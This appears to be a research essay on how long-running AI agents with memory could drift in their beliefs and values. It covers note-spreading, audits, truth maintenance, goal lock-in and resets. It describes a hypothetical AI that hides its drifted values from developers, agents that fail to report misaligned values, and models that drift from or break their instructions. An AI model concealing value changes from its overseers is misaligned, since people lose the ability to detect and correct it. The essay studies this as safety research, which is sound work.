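By 2026, Redwood Research considered spread after release the most plausible near-term way for an AI to become consistently hostile to its developers. It called this "still quite unlikely right now" because current systems were unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning, but it expected the risk to grow as these abilities improved.

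### Whether memory selects less harshly than training

One reply to Redwood is that reinforcement learning has already applied the same kind of selection more harshly, over a great many attempts. If power-seeking values were easy to find and likely to be selected, training would probably have produced them already. If it hasn't, a store of text notes is unlikely to do so, because the model's parameters stay the same and few notes could make a well-behaved model dangerous. On this view, the faults most likely to spread are those already visible in training, such as careless work and cheating on tests.

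The reply also points to a trade-off, because judging notes by longer-term results means judging them less often. Conclusion B needed about 48 rounds to reach half of uses. That would take about seven weeks if the agent judges its notes every day, but 24 years if it judges them by how projects have turned out after six months. Notes that help quickly should therefore outcompete notes that serve a long-term plan.

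People who take Redwood's side answer that an AI has more reason to think ahead in use than in training. What it does in a training exercise normally affects the world afterward only through changes to its own parameters. But an AI working on a real project may return to it next week, and can protect its plans by influencing what it will remember then. It also doesn't need 48 rounds of blind selection if it can work out immediately which note would have the desired effect.

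The mind-virus experiments support both sides to some extent. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that text that changes agents' goals can survive in their files after their contexts are cleared, but the researchers had to breed such text deliberately. The reply is also weaker for memories that aren't text. An agent might store its network's internal activity or change its parameters through online training, and people know much less about what could spread that way.

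### Accumulated random change

Values could also change without any tendency to spread. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) proposed the "Alignment Drift Hypothesis", which holds that an AI that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if its developers keep only those that look aligned on a fixed but unreliable test. They don't think this always happens.

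In one hypothetical scenario, an AI called Agent-0 needs long-term memory for research lasting months. Sometimes it deliberately revises its values after thinking about moral philosophy. At other times, it notices that its attitude to something, such as democracy, has changed, but doesn't know why. At first the changes are obvious, and developers quickly correct them. As Agent-0 becomes more strategic, it starts to keep its new values secret.

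A simple calculation shows what the hypothesis depends on. Suppose each modification has a 0.1% chance of introducing a fault that the test misses. After 1,000 modifications, the chance of at least one such fault is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

Whether faults accumulate depends on why the test misses them. If a test misses one fault in ten by chance, a fault has only one chance in ten billion of surviving ten tests. But if the test always misses the same kind of fault, repeating it won't help, and these faults will accumulate. The hypothesis therefore depends heavily on the test being fixed. Developers who kept finding new kinds of test could prevent much of the drift, at least while the AI wasn't trying to pass them.

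Shao and colleagues measured gradual change of this kind in models that trained themselves. Over 200 steps of training on coding problems the models had set themselves, the share of safe responses to harmful requests trended clearly downward. This could happen without anything openly harmful in the training data. In one model, further safety training raised the share only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which did not restore its original level. The customer-service agent's conduct, by contrast, collapsed soon after a single refund. A single memory like that is much easier to find and delete than small changes to millions of parameters. The self-trained models' decline looks more like a side effect of learning to code than random drift, because it was steady and pure chance would have made some models safer.

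### What better checking would change

A superintelligence would check its memory far better than GPT-4o-mini does, and Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that this could matter a great deal. The medical agent's accuracy was 13.0% when it stored everything, and 42.7% when it compared its work with known answers and deleted records that had led to poor results. A superintelligence could give itself a check nearly as strict for questions whose answers it can verify, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid. But nobody has a list of correct answers for checking an estimate of a reservoir's value over fifty years.

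Greater ability has not consistently protected current agents. In the experiment with histories, GPT-5 had the lowest rate of harmful responses, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, another leading model at the time, had the highest. Newer models almost perfectly resisted pressure to change goals, yet most of them followed a weaker model's bad record. We can't simply extrapolate from these results to a superintelligence, because none of the experiments gave a very capable agent years to manage its own memory or followed competing notes through hundreds of rounds.

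How greater ability helps also depends on what has gone wrong. An agent with a false belief about a reservoir normally wants to find the mistake, so better checking helps it. An agent that has adopted a new value may read the note that led it to that value and agree with it. Redwood Research suggested regularly asking an AI whether its memory shows signs of misaligned values spreading, but warned that an AI that already endorses such a value may choose not to report it.

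## Recording reasons and rechecking conclusions

When the pipeline opened, several hundred of the water agent's notes became doubtful at once. The agent had stored its conclusions without the reasoning behind them, so it could find the affected notes only by checking every note. An agent that also stored its reasons could keep using cached conclusions and still withdraw those that depended on something that had changed.

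### Withdrawing a premise

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program for doing this, called a truth maintenance system. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) explains how it works. The program stores each conclusion with one or more reasons, and each reason lists the beliefs that must hold for the conclusion to follow. The program accepts a conclusion only if a noncircular chain of reasons connects it to the agent's premises. Whenever the agent adds or removes a reason, the program works out again which conclusions to accept.

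Suppose the water agent holds four beliefs.

| Belief | Reason |
|---|---|
| The northern reservoir supplies most of the city's water | Premise |
| Droughts in the north can last eighteen months | Premise |
| Keep the northern reservoir at least four-fifths full | Both premises together |
| Hire a second crew to maintain the northern dam | The reservoir must stay four-fifths full |

When the pipeline opens, the agent withdraws the premise that the northern reservoir supplies most of the water. The four-fifths figure has lost its only reason, so the program withdraws it, and then the plan to hire a second crew. The belief about droughts stays. The agent would still need a week of computing to find the right new level, but it learns almost immediately that it can't rely on the old one. If it had recorded a second reason for hiring the crew, such as an inspector's report of cracks in the dam,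 the program would have kept that plan.

The rule against circular support helps against memes. Suppose the agent derived "stored water is always worth having" from the four-fifths figure, and later used that note as a reason for keeping the reservoir full. Each conclusion would support the other, and an agent that checked only whether each had some support would keep both forever. Doyle's program withdraws both as soon as the original premise is removed.

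A reason can also list exceptions. The agent might believe that the northern reservoir is the main source *unless* a new source has opened. Recording the pipeline's opening would then be enough to withdraw the belief. But the agent must think of the exception and write it down. The program doesn't interpret beliefs, so the agent must also specify which ones conflict. Truth maintenance would therefore have identified the beliefs that depended on the water agent's outdated premise, but it wouldn't have detected that the premise was outdated.

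According to Doyle, if the reasons have no exceptions, the number of steps needed to update the beliefs grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs. For 100,000 beliefs that is $10^{15}$ steps, or about 12 days for a processor that does a billion per second, though an update usually takes far fewer. If the reasons have exceptions, the number of steps in a typical system grows exponentially in the worst case.

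### Tracking sets of assumptions

Doyle's program works with one set of accepted beliefs at a time, which makes it awkward for an agent to compare a future with the pipeline to one without it. The computer scientist Johan de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, designed a version that labels every belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. The agent only has to read a belief's label to find out whether it still holds under different assumptions. Two contradictory assumptions can stay in the store because the program blocks only conclusions that depend on both.

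The labels can become very long. Suppose the city will run short of water if there is a drought and the population grows, or if a main pipe bursts. It can afford a new pumping station if it raises taxes or takes out a loan. The conclusion "build a pumping station" needs both a shortage and the money, so it holds under four sets of assumptions:

- drought, population growth and a tax rise
- drought, population growth and a loan
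- a burst main and a tax rise
- a burst main and a loan

If a conclusion rests on $k$ beliefs and each belief holds under two separate sets of assumptions, the conclusion's label can contain $2^k$ sets, which is 1,024 for ten beliefs and more than a billion for thirty. The number of possible sets also doubles with each added assumption, because an assumption is either in a set or not. A thousand assumptions give $2^{1000}$ possible sets, a number with 302 digits.

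De Kleer nevertheless found the method practical with about a thousand assumptions. The program drops any set that contains a smaller sufficient one, so it doesn't list "drought, a burst main and a loan" when "a burst main and a loan" is enough. It also drops contradictory sets. If the law forbids tax rises during a drought, the program drops every set that contains both. De Kleer thought only a quite cleverly constructed problem would make the program consider every combination. But DeCoste (1991) reported that labels tend to grow combinatorially as problems become more complex. DeCoste proposed compressing them, which saves work when the program builds a label but can make the label slower to consult.

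An agent doesn't need complete labels to prevent drift. If each note lists only the notes it came from directly, the record grows in proportion to the number of reasons, and the agent can follow the links when it needs to. The exponential growth comes from working out in advance what would hold under every combination of assumptions.

### Whether reasons are clutter

Some philosophers think a limited mind shouldn't keep such records at all. Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people generally can't remember their reasons for believing things, and shouldn't try. As Feldman (1989) explained in a review, Harman thought keeping track of reasons would clutter people's minds with information they don't need. If they had to give up every belief whose justification they had forgotten, they would lose most of their beliefs. Harman proposed instead that people should abandon a belief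 only when they positively believe their reasons for it were bad. When new information forces a change, they should add and drop as few beliefs as possible.

This advice is sensible for people, but it could protect an error that has already spread. Suppose 300 of the water agent's notes assume that the city depends on the northern reservoir, and one note reports that the pipeline has opened. Accepting the report would change 300 beliefs, while rejecting it would change only one. Counting changes therefore favours the belief with the most copies, although Harman also wanted beliefs to explain one another, which might favour the report.

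People keep beliefs after losing the evidence for them. In debriefing experiments, researchers give participants false evidence, such as an invented test score, and later admit the deception. Many participants still believe what the false evidence suggested. Harman saw this as a sign that people don't keep track of their justifications. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) replies that these participants are irrational even by Harman's standard, because the debriefing gives them a positive reason to reject their evidence. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argue more generally that a theory of how to revise beliefs can't work unless it takes account of the arguments that support them.

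In 1990 Peter Gärdenfors added the objection that keeping track of the sources of beliefs takes more effort than it is worth, because justifications rarely fail and most beliefs remain justified anyway. Doyle replied that Gärdenfors had not estimated this effort or compared it with the alternative. Gärdenfors preferred to rank beliefs by how reluctantly the agent should give them up, and hoped to work out from the ranking which beliefs were reasons for others. Doyle pointed out that a ranking with all that information would take roughly as much work to update as the reasons themselves. This is a good reply, though Doyle had no precise estimate for the ranking either.

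Doyle also observed that an agent can record its reasons without always using them. A later program by Doyle and Michael Wellman consulted its recorded reasons only when convenient. A bounded agent could likewise ignore its records in daily work and consult them when a premise fails.

The argument from clutter is much weaker for a machine with ample storage. If each of 100,000 notes lists the numbers of 20 others it depends on, at eight bytes per number, the record takes 16 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. Keeping it could save a lot of work even if premises seldom fail. If 300 notes depend on a failed premise, the agent could re-derive them in less than two weeks at an hour each, while re-deriving the whole store would take more than eleven years.

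Clutter could still distract a language model that had to read every reason, as irrelevant notes seem to have distracted the models that Lin and colleagues tested. The agent can avoid this by keeping its reasons in a separate file. It also doesn't have to resolve every conflict it finds there. Harman (1984) noted that even the rule "avoid inconsistency" has exceptions, and someone without time to find the mistaken belief may do better to avoid drawing conclusions from the conflict. De Kleer's program similarly blocks conclusions that depend on contradictory assumptions.

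A more serious difficulty is that an agent may not know its reasons. When a neural network estimates the value of a full reservoir, it computes the answer using millions of parameters, not a short list of premises. The agent may then write down a plausible reason that had little to do with the estimate. For example, a plan might come from the note about stored water while the agent records "long droughts" as the reason. If the note is later withdrawn, the plan will remain in place.

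### Proofs that a computer can check

An agent can also recheck a conclusion directly, and for some conclusions this takes far less work than deriving them. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Finding a proof may take years of failed attempts, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. Programs such as Lean do this automatically for proofs written in a formal language.

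In November 2026 a system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. It concerns polynomials whose value stays between 0 and 1 however one sets a list of yes-or-no inputs. The influence of an input is the average squared change in the value when that input flips. Turturean (2026), in *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, shows that if the polynomial has degree $d$ and variance $V$, at least one input has an influence of at least

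$$\left(\frac{V}{d}\right)^7.$$

It follows that on most inputs, an ordinary computer can closely approximate a quantum algorithm's chance of answering "yes" without exponentially more looks at the data.

The conjecture goes back to a 2008 lecture by Scott Aaronson. The system found the proof on the third day of its run, and Lean then checked the main theorem. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that two independent implementations of Lean repeated the check, and that anyone can run it again. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson wrote that he did not fully understand the proof but considered it correct. So a reasoner can safely rely on a conclusion it did not derive and can't fully follow.

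Such a check also resists memetic drift, because Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how familiar its ideas are or how often an agent has used them. An agent whose notes were full of catchy falsehoods might waste a lot of time on bad proofs, but Lean would reject them. Theorems, like the multiplication table, also don't become outdated.

With the certificate, people need to check only that the formal statement means what they intended. *A Machine-Verified Proof of a Quantum-Optimization Conjecture* (Kol, Ben-Shahar and colleagues, 2026) settled a problem that had been open for more than a decade. A language model supplied the proof and Lean checked it, so people had to confirm only that the formal statement expressed the conjecture. Four computer scientists went further with the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and worked through the argument itself. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis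 Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) presents a shorter version that is easier to follow but proves a weaker bound.

For the water agent, the proof could matter less than whether the formal statement matches the real network. The agent might give a valid proof that a pumping schedule never lets a tank run dry, but base it on an outdated model of the network that leaves out the pipeline.

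### Forecasts and strategic judgements

Many practical conclusions are easy to check only in part. Anyone can confirm the length of the best tour of Sweden by adding up the distances, but proving that no shorter tour exists took an enormous amount of computing. The water agent can quickly check that a plan stays within its budget and supplies every district, but checking that no better plan exists may be as hard as finding the plan.

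Forecasts don't have certificates of this kind. If the agent predicts that the city will need 20% more water in thirty years, it can check the arithmetic and the population figures, but no program can confirm that the agent has thought of everything important. A strategic judgement such as "reservoirs are a better investment than pipes" is even harder to check, because the city will never see the results of the policy it didn't choose.

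The agent can still learn how reliable such beliefs tend to be. Feldman made a similar suggestion in reply to Harman. He had forgotten why he believed that Mario Cuomo was the governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right, and he thought this was reason enough to keep the belief. He thought it would be unjustified to believe that next Sunday would be sunny with neither a forecast nor a track record to support the belief. If the water agent gave 100 forecasts an 80% chance each and only 60 came true, it would know to trust its forecasts less. However, it would not know which of its current forecasts were wrong, and it would have to wait thirty years for the results of the longest ones.

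So if false ideas build up in a capable agent, we should expect them mostly among beliefs like these, where a mistake could survive many rounds of checking.

### How many notes to audit

Conclusion B, the less accurate rule that was easier to retrieve, multiplied by about 1.1 each round while it was rare. If the agent removes a fraction $q$ of B's copies every round, B dies out when

$$1.1(1-q) < 1,$$

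which means that $q$ must be more than about 9.1%. An audit rarely catches everything it examines. If the agent audits a fraction $s$ of its notes and catches a fraction $d$ of the false ones among them, it removes $sd$ of B's copies. An agent that catches half must therefore audit more than 18.2% of its notes in each round. The table shows what happens to 100 copies of B at different audit rates, assuming that the store has room for more.

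| Share of notes audited each round, with half of the errors caught | Change in B's copies each round | Copies after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +10% | about 11,700 |
| 10% | +4.5% | about 900 |
| 18% | +0.1% | about 105 |
| 20% | −1% | about 60 |
| 40% | −12% | fewer than one |

An idea that spreads faster is much harder to stop. If B doubled every round, the agent would have to remove more than half of B's copies each round. An audit that caught only half of the errors would therefore fail even if it covered the whole store.

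Whether a bounded agent can complete the necessary audits depends on how much faster it can check a note than re-derive it. In a store of 100,000 notes, auditing 18.2% means auditing 18,200 notes per round. Re-deriving them at an hour each would take more than two years. Checking them would take about 13 days at a minute each, or about five hours at a second each.

Recorded reasons could reduce the work much further. Suppose that when the agent catches one false copy, it can trace and remove all the others from the same source. If it audits only 1% of its notes each round and still catches half of the errors it examines, each copy has a 0.5% chance per round of being caught and leading the agent to the rest. If B starts with one copy and grows by 10% a round, the agent has an even chance of catching it within about 28 rounds, when B has about 14 copies. The chance reaches 99% after about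 48 rounds, when B still has fewer than 100 copies, less than 0.1% of the store.

This strongly supports the view that an agent can reuse its conclusions without letting bad ones take over. A thousand checks per round are enough in this example because a false idea becomes easier to find as it spreads. The agent would sometimes withdraw good conclusions that rested partly on B and have to derive them again. But the calculation relies on the assumption that missing one copy of B doesn't make the agent more likely to miss the next.

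### An auditor that makes the same mistake

The calculation assumes that the audit has an even chance of catching each false note. But an audit could also catch half of the errors by catching every copy of some false ideas and no copies of others. Repeating it wouldn't help, because it would miss the same ideas each time, like the fixed test in the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. Tracing families wouldn't help either, because the agent would never catch a first copy of those ideas to trace the rest from.

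Suppose an agent's store of notes contains 100 copies of a false idea that the agent can recognise as false and 100 copies of another that it believes. In each round, both grow by 10%, then the agent audits 40% of its notes and removes the errors it recognises. After ten rounds, about two copies of the first idea remain, while the second has grown to about 259 copies, so the total number of errors has risen from 200 to 261. Yet the audits found about 44 errors in the first round and only one in the tenth, so an agent judging by its audits would conclude that the store has few errors left.

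This could easily happen to the water agent. An auditor checking whether the benefits of the plan to build another reservoir justify the price might estimate those benefits using the note "stored water is always worth having". The plan would pass, and the agent might record the successful audit as a further reason to trust the note.

A second auditor helps if it makes different mistakes. If each auditor catches half of the errors and their failures are independent, together they catch 75%, and the share of notes they must audit to stop B falls from 18.2% to 12.1%. If both miss the same ideas, the second adds nothing. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) used agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI to find and write up mathematical proofs, and had the two families of models review each other's work. Using different developers'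 models probably makes shared mistakes less likely, though models that learned from similar text may still share some misconceptions. The project also used Lean, a proof checker that doesn't learn from text.

A measurement can provide the same independence for beliefs about the world. A meter at the northern reservoir would show how much water the city was drawing, regardless of what the agent had assumed in its notes. The agent could also test its auditor by planting notes it knows to be false and counting how many the auditor finds. This would reveal some weaknesses, but only for kinds of error the agent could think of planting.

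The rules for choosing auditors, meters and sample sizes are also cached conclusions, but there are few of them. If an agent had twenty such rules and each took an hour to re-derive, it could recheck them all in less than a day each month, although it would still use the rest of its beliefs to judge them. Restoring an earlier copy of the rules would undo any later changes, but it would not fix mistakes that were there from the start.

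## Whether exactly stored goals stop the drift

A bounded agent may be unable to recheck all its notes, but it has far fewer terminal goals. The water agent has only one, which fits in a sentence. If the agent could keep that sentence intact for fifty years, errors in its other notes might waste money without changing what it wants.

### Copying a goal without errors

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that goals could survive far longer than that. They assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and defined it as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. With AGI, they argued, people could build institutions that would pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argued that this is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable.

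The argument starts with digital error correction. Computers store data as bits, ones and zeros that occasionally flip by accident. A computer can correct these flips by keeping several copies of each bit and regularly resetting them all to the majority value. An error then survives only if most of the copies flip between two resets.

Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on a given day, and the computer resets the copies daily. The water agent's goal is 1,000 characters long, or 8,000 bits. The chance of any error in fifty years is about 0.2% with one copy of each bit and about one in ten trillion with three.

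Finnveden and colleagues also considered much larger specifications, such as an entire artificial mind that an institution could store. This mind would have discussed hard cases with the people who set the goal and could judge new cases. The table shows what would happen to a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) over a billion years at the same error rate.

| Copies of each bit | Wrong bits after a billion years |
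|---|---|
| 1 | about half of all the bits |
| 3 | about two million |
| 5 | almost certainly none (a 1 in 10,000 chance of any) |

These figures assume that the copies fail independently, but an earthquake under the data centre could destroy them all at once. The institution would therefore also keep copies in different parts of the world and replace any that it lost. Error correction works for computation too, if several machines do each part of a calculation and pass on the most common result. The number of machines needed grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from a thousand operations to a billion only triples it.

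Finnveden and colleagues considered this part of their argument solid. They were less sure that AI systems would keep acting on the stored goal, because they could not rule out every source of drift. They still thought it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They were especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they thought it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

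### A goal in a separate file

How much exact storage helps depends on where an AI's goals are. If they are in their own file, separate from everything the AI learns, storing that file redundantly would solve most of the problem, and the more elaborate precautions that Finnveden and colleagues discuss would be largely unnecessary.

An agent with such a file can test any sub-goal against it. The water agent could ask whether a full northern reservoir would give more people safe water than new pipes would. The answer wouldn't depend on how often "stored water is always worth having" had come up in its searches.

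But the agent has to use its beliefs to do the test. If its model of the network leaves out the pipeline, the reservoir will pass, and the agent will spend the money meant for the lead pipes on reservoirs even though its goal hasn't changed. An exact goal therefore doesn't prevent drift in beliefs and sub-goals, or the harm this does, but it makes the harm easier to undo. Once the agent learns of the pipeline, the same test will lead it to favour spending on the pipes, and it will have no reason to resist the change, unlike an agent that had come to want full reservoirs for their own sake.

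The agent might also edit the file, and error correction would then preserve the edit. It normally has a good reason not to, since an agent that wants safe water can expect less safe water if it stops wanting it. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that perfectly rational agents preserve their goals if they foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge those effects by their current goals.

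*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines whether this remains true of bounded agents. It finds that slightly wrong beliefs do limited damage that doesn't grow over time, if the agent always makes the best choice given those beliefs. But an agent that sometimes makes slightly worse choices can lose more and more by modifying itself.

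The reason is that the agent cares less about the distant future. Suppose it can gain at most one unit of value per step and values each unit 10% less for every step it has to wait. Its whole future is then worth at most 10 units. A change to its goals that ruined everything from 66 steps ahead would cost it 10 units at that point, but only

$$10 \times 0.9^{66} \approx 0.0096$$

units from today's point of view. An agent that makes mistakes of up to 0.01 units might accept the change. In general, if its mistakes cost up to $\varepsilon$ and it multiplies the value of each unit by $\gamma$ for every step of waiting, its loss by step $t$ can reach

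$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

In the example, the possible loss grows from 0.01 at the first step to the full 10 by the 67th.

This is a worst case because it assumes that the agent can change itself however it likes and that nobody corrects it. A designer could prevent such changes by making the file read-only for the agent, much as Lenat protected part of EURISKO's code. The reassuring result about wrong beliefs assumes that the error in the agent's beliefs never exceeds a fixed size, so it doesn't cover an agent whose false notes multiply.

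### Goals that depend on concepts and habits

AI systems might not have a separate file of goals. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people, the only general intelligence we know, seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AGI does the same, anything it learns could occasionally shift its values. Error correction can't prevent this, because it only ensures that a computer stores data accurately and runs its programs correctly, including the programs that do the learning.

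An institution could stop an AI from learning, but an AI whose bits never change can still behave differently in new circumstances. Suppose the water agent learned what "safe" means when the city worried about bacteria and lead, and chemists later discover that a common industrial compound in the water is harmful. The agent may or may not count water containing the compound as safe. Error correction would not fix a wrong answer, because it only repairs bits that have changed, and none have.

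A goal stored in a separate file has the same weakness, because the agent must interpret it using concepts it has learned. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which the agent defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model of the world may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and it must work out what its goal now means. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a related failure, in which nothing in the agent's learned model matches the description in its goal. The agent then either fails or keeps searching for a match.

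De Blanc tried to solve the problem by translating between an agent's old and new models. In one example, an agent thinks its corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that there are five. De Blanc's program looked for the translation that made the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible.

| Place in the five-place corridor | Matching place in the four-place corridor |
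|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent's goal translates sensibly, because the old right-hand end corresponds to the new one. But if the goal had been to stand in the third place, the same table would send the agent to the fourth. That is correct if its programmer wanted it next to the right-hand end, but wrong if the programmer wanted it two steps from the left. The stored goal doesn't show which one the programmer wanted, because both descriptions fit the same place in the old corridor. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

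Some concepts are safer to build a goal on than others. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) considered two agents that make the same predictions using different internal concepts. They proved that one agent can be sure its concept will translate into the other's only if the concept meets two conditions. Each part of what the agents observe must be enough to reveal the concept's value, and once they know that value, one part must give no further information about another. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, but "everyone in the city has safe water" fails the first, because a sample from one district can't reveal whether the other districts' water is safe. A later version of the water agent may still understand the goal correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

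Memetic drift can also affect a terminal goal by changing how the agent interprets it. If most of the water agent's notes discuss safe water in terms of how many days' supply the city has stored, the agent may start to judge safety by days of supply. It would then conclude that full reservoirs meet the goal, even though the goal's wording had never changed. This is a conjecture, but it assumes only that an agent's concepts depend partly on the notes it reads most often.

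### Consulting an earlier version

Finnveden and colleagues proposed several precautions for AI systems whose goals might drift. In a difficult case, an institution could start an unchanged early copy of an AI, give it only the facts it needs, and ask for its judgement. Since the choice of facts could influence the answer, the institution could brief several copies differently and let them discuss the case. Early copies could also supervise systems that had learned more, and block anything catastrophic.

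Another precaution is to let many systems vote. If 11 systems each have a 10% chance of having drifted, and they drift independently, the chance that most of them have drifted is only about 0.03%. But if the same persuasive argument changes them all, they will all vote the wrong way.

All this would take far more computation than just acting, so a bounded agent would have to save it for important decisions, and it might use its drifted notes to judge which decisions are important.

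### Restoring an old copy

Suppose the city restores the water agent in the twentieth year to a copy from the end of its second year. This removes the note about stored water, the hundreds of notes based on the reservoir figure, and any habits the agent has formed since. It also removes everything useful the agent has learned in eighteen years, such as which pumps tend to fail. The restored agent has the original four-fifths figure, which was correct in the second year but is now out of date, and it doesn't know that the pipeline exists.

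Formation Research, which studies the risk of harmful lock-in, describes the same mismatch, in which a restarted AI returns to earlier goals that no longer fit the world. It suggests restarts for the opposite purpose, to make a digital dictator lose power.

The restored water agent has to catch up on eighteen years of events. Meter readings, repair bills and council minutes would give it fairly direct evidence, but working through them all would take a lot of computing. Reading the later agent's notes would be much quicker, but could pass on the drift that the city was trying to remove.

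The fund-management experiments are the closest test of this. In one by Menon and colleagues, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash took over after an older model had drifted away from maximising profit for 30 steps. They generally drifted further, although their instructions still gave profit as the goal and neither had drifted when starting afresh. In another simulation, models had to put insured patients first in an emergency-room queue while messages urged them to prioritise the sickest. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over that task, and Menon and colleagues suspected that its simplicity made recovery easier. These models were continuing a weaker model's work, so a restored agent reading notes by a later version of itself might do better or worse.

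Even if the restored agent reads the notes critically, bad ideas can spread again. Conclusion B, which was less accurate than A but easier to retrieve, gained 10% on A in every round. Suppose the restored agent keeps all the notes on A, rejects some notes on B, and then uses the same search program as before. Over repeated resets, B declines only if each reset removes more than B has gained since the last one.

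| Rounds between resets | B's gain on A between resets | Share of B's notes the restored agent must reject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1-fold | more than 9% |
| 10 | 2.6-fold | more than 61% |
| 24 | 9.8-fold | more than 90% |
| 48 | 97-fold | more than 99% |

A reset therefore works like an audit by someone who hasn't read the notes. The restored agent is less likely to share a mistake that developed later, though it keeps its original ones. Frequent resets make the filtering easier, but the agent then spends more time catching up. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an institution can't constantly reset every system and still act competently. Correcting the search program's bias towards B, as described earlier, would help more.

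### Hanson on digital minds

The economist Robin Hanson thinks artificial minds might drift for the same reasons human cultures do. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* argues that norms and status markers now change faster within each culture than they did a few centuries ago. The world also has fewer distinct cultures, and harmful norms are less likely to destroy the cultures that hold them. Norms can therefore drift in harmful directions, and Hanson gives falling fertility as one apparent result. If people make digital minds like themselves, those minds will get their values from a culture too and may inherit the problem.

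Hanson doesn't conclude that digital minds' drift would be worse than ours relative to their faster pace of life. People could copy digital minds so quickly that the minds' wages would fall to subsistence level, bringing back strong selection against harmful norms. Cheap communication would make cultures more alike, but the transition to digital life might make them more different. Hanson also worries that strict human control would prolong the drift by stopping digital minds from forming their own cultures. He thinks we should let their values change about as much as human values would have changed without them.

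The change could be very fast in calendar time. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases Hanson as saying that the economy doubles roughly every 15 years. If a digital economy doubled every three months and its culture changed as much per doubling as ours does, a century of change would take about 20 months.

Several people have challenged Hanson's view. In Lantz's paraphrase of one debate, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that instrumental values change a lot, while core values, such as experiencing happiness, change much less. Hanson answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people often can't tell which of their goals are fundamental. In another debate, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most people from the past would, on reflection, endorse most of our values. Hanson replies that they might dislike some changes, such as our lack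 of respect for elders and our abandonment of their gods. A commenter on *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* says that earlier people do not endorse such drift, and that AI adds new causes of it. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that an AI worried about drift might refuse to build improved versions of itself, since it couldn't be sure they would share its goals.

Finnveden and colleagues give reasons to expect less drift than Hanson expects. Human values change partly because people age, die and give in to social pressure, and designers could reduce or remove these causes in AI. Hanson's argument is strongest for separate minds that learn their values from one another. It is weaker for a single agent with a fixed goal, unless the agent runs as many copies that pick up norms from one another. The copies might be so alike that they all share a harmful norm, and selection among them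 then couldn't remove it.

### Telling justified change from drift

An agent should change its sub-goals when it learns something relevant. If the water agent lets the northern reservoir's level fall after the pipeline opens, it is doing its job. An observer who sees only that the reservoir is emptier can't tell whether the agent has adapted or drifted. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that researchers have proposed several measures of goal drift but have no standard way to distinguish it from acceptable adaptation.

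Sometimes the answer depends on whose goal we use as the standard. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents increasingly broke their instructions when something in their surroundings appealed to a competing value such as privacy or security. The person who wrote the instructions would call this drift, but someone whose data the agent had protected might call it good judgement. Sub-goals are easier to assess if we know the terminal goal they should serve.

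Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs that an AI's values have drifted after it has learned something new:

- Its wishes clearly contradict the values it started with.
- A less-informed version, after hearing an accurate summary, is confident that it has broken a rule they never wanted broken.
- Its judgement depends on something that it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

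An observer with access to copies of the agent could also run experiments on its sub-goals. The table shows what we would expect in clear cases.

| What the observer does | If new evidence caused the change | If copying and reuse caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the evidence that the agent cites | The agent returns to its old sub-goal | The agent keeps the new one |
| Adds ten more copies of a note, with no new evidence | Nothing changes | The agent becomes more confident |
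| Gives an early copy the evidence without the notes | It usually reaches the same conclusion | It usually doesn't |

Adding copies of a note is perhaps the most direct test of memetic drift, because the agent then sees the idea more often but has no more evidence for it. The records of reasons described earlier would help an observer choose which evidence to remove.

These tests can still mislead. The year-two water agent would probably object strongly if told only that its successor had let the reservoir fall to one-fifth full, so the summary must also mention the pipeline. An early copy may also reject a sound conclusion because it can't follow the reasoning, or accept a false one because of a bias it has always had. A strong bias could produce the same conclusion whatever the order of the arguments, just as a slight bias led Tanaka's group of 800 agents to the same answer every time.

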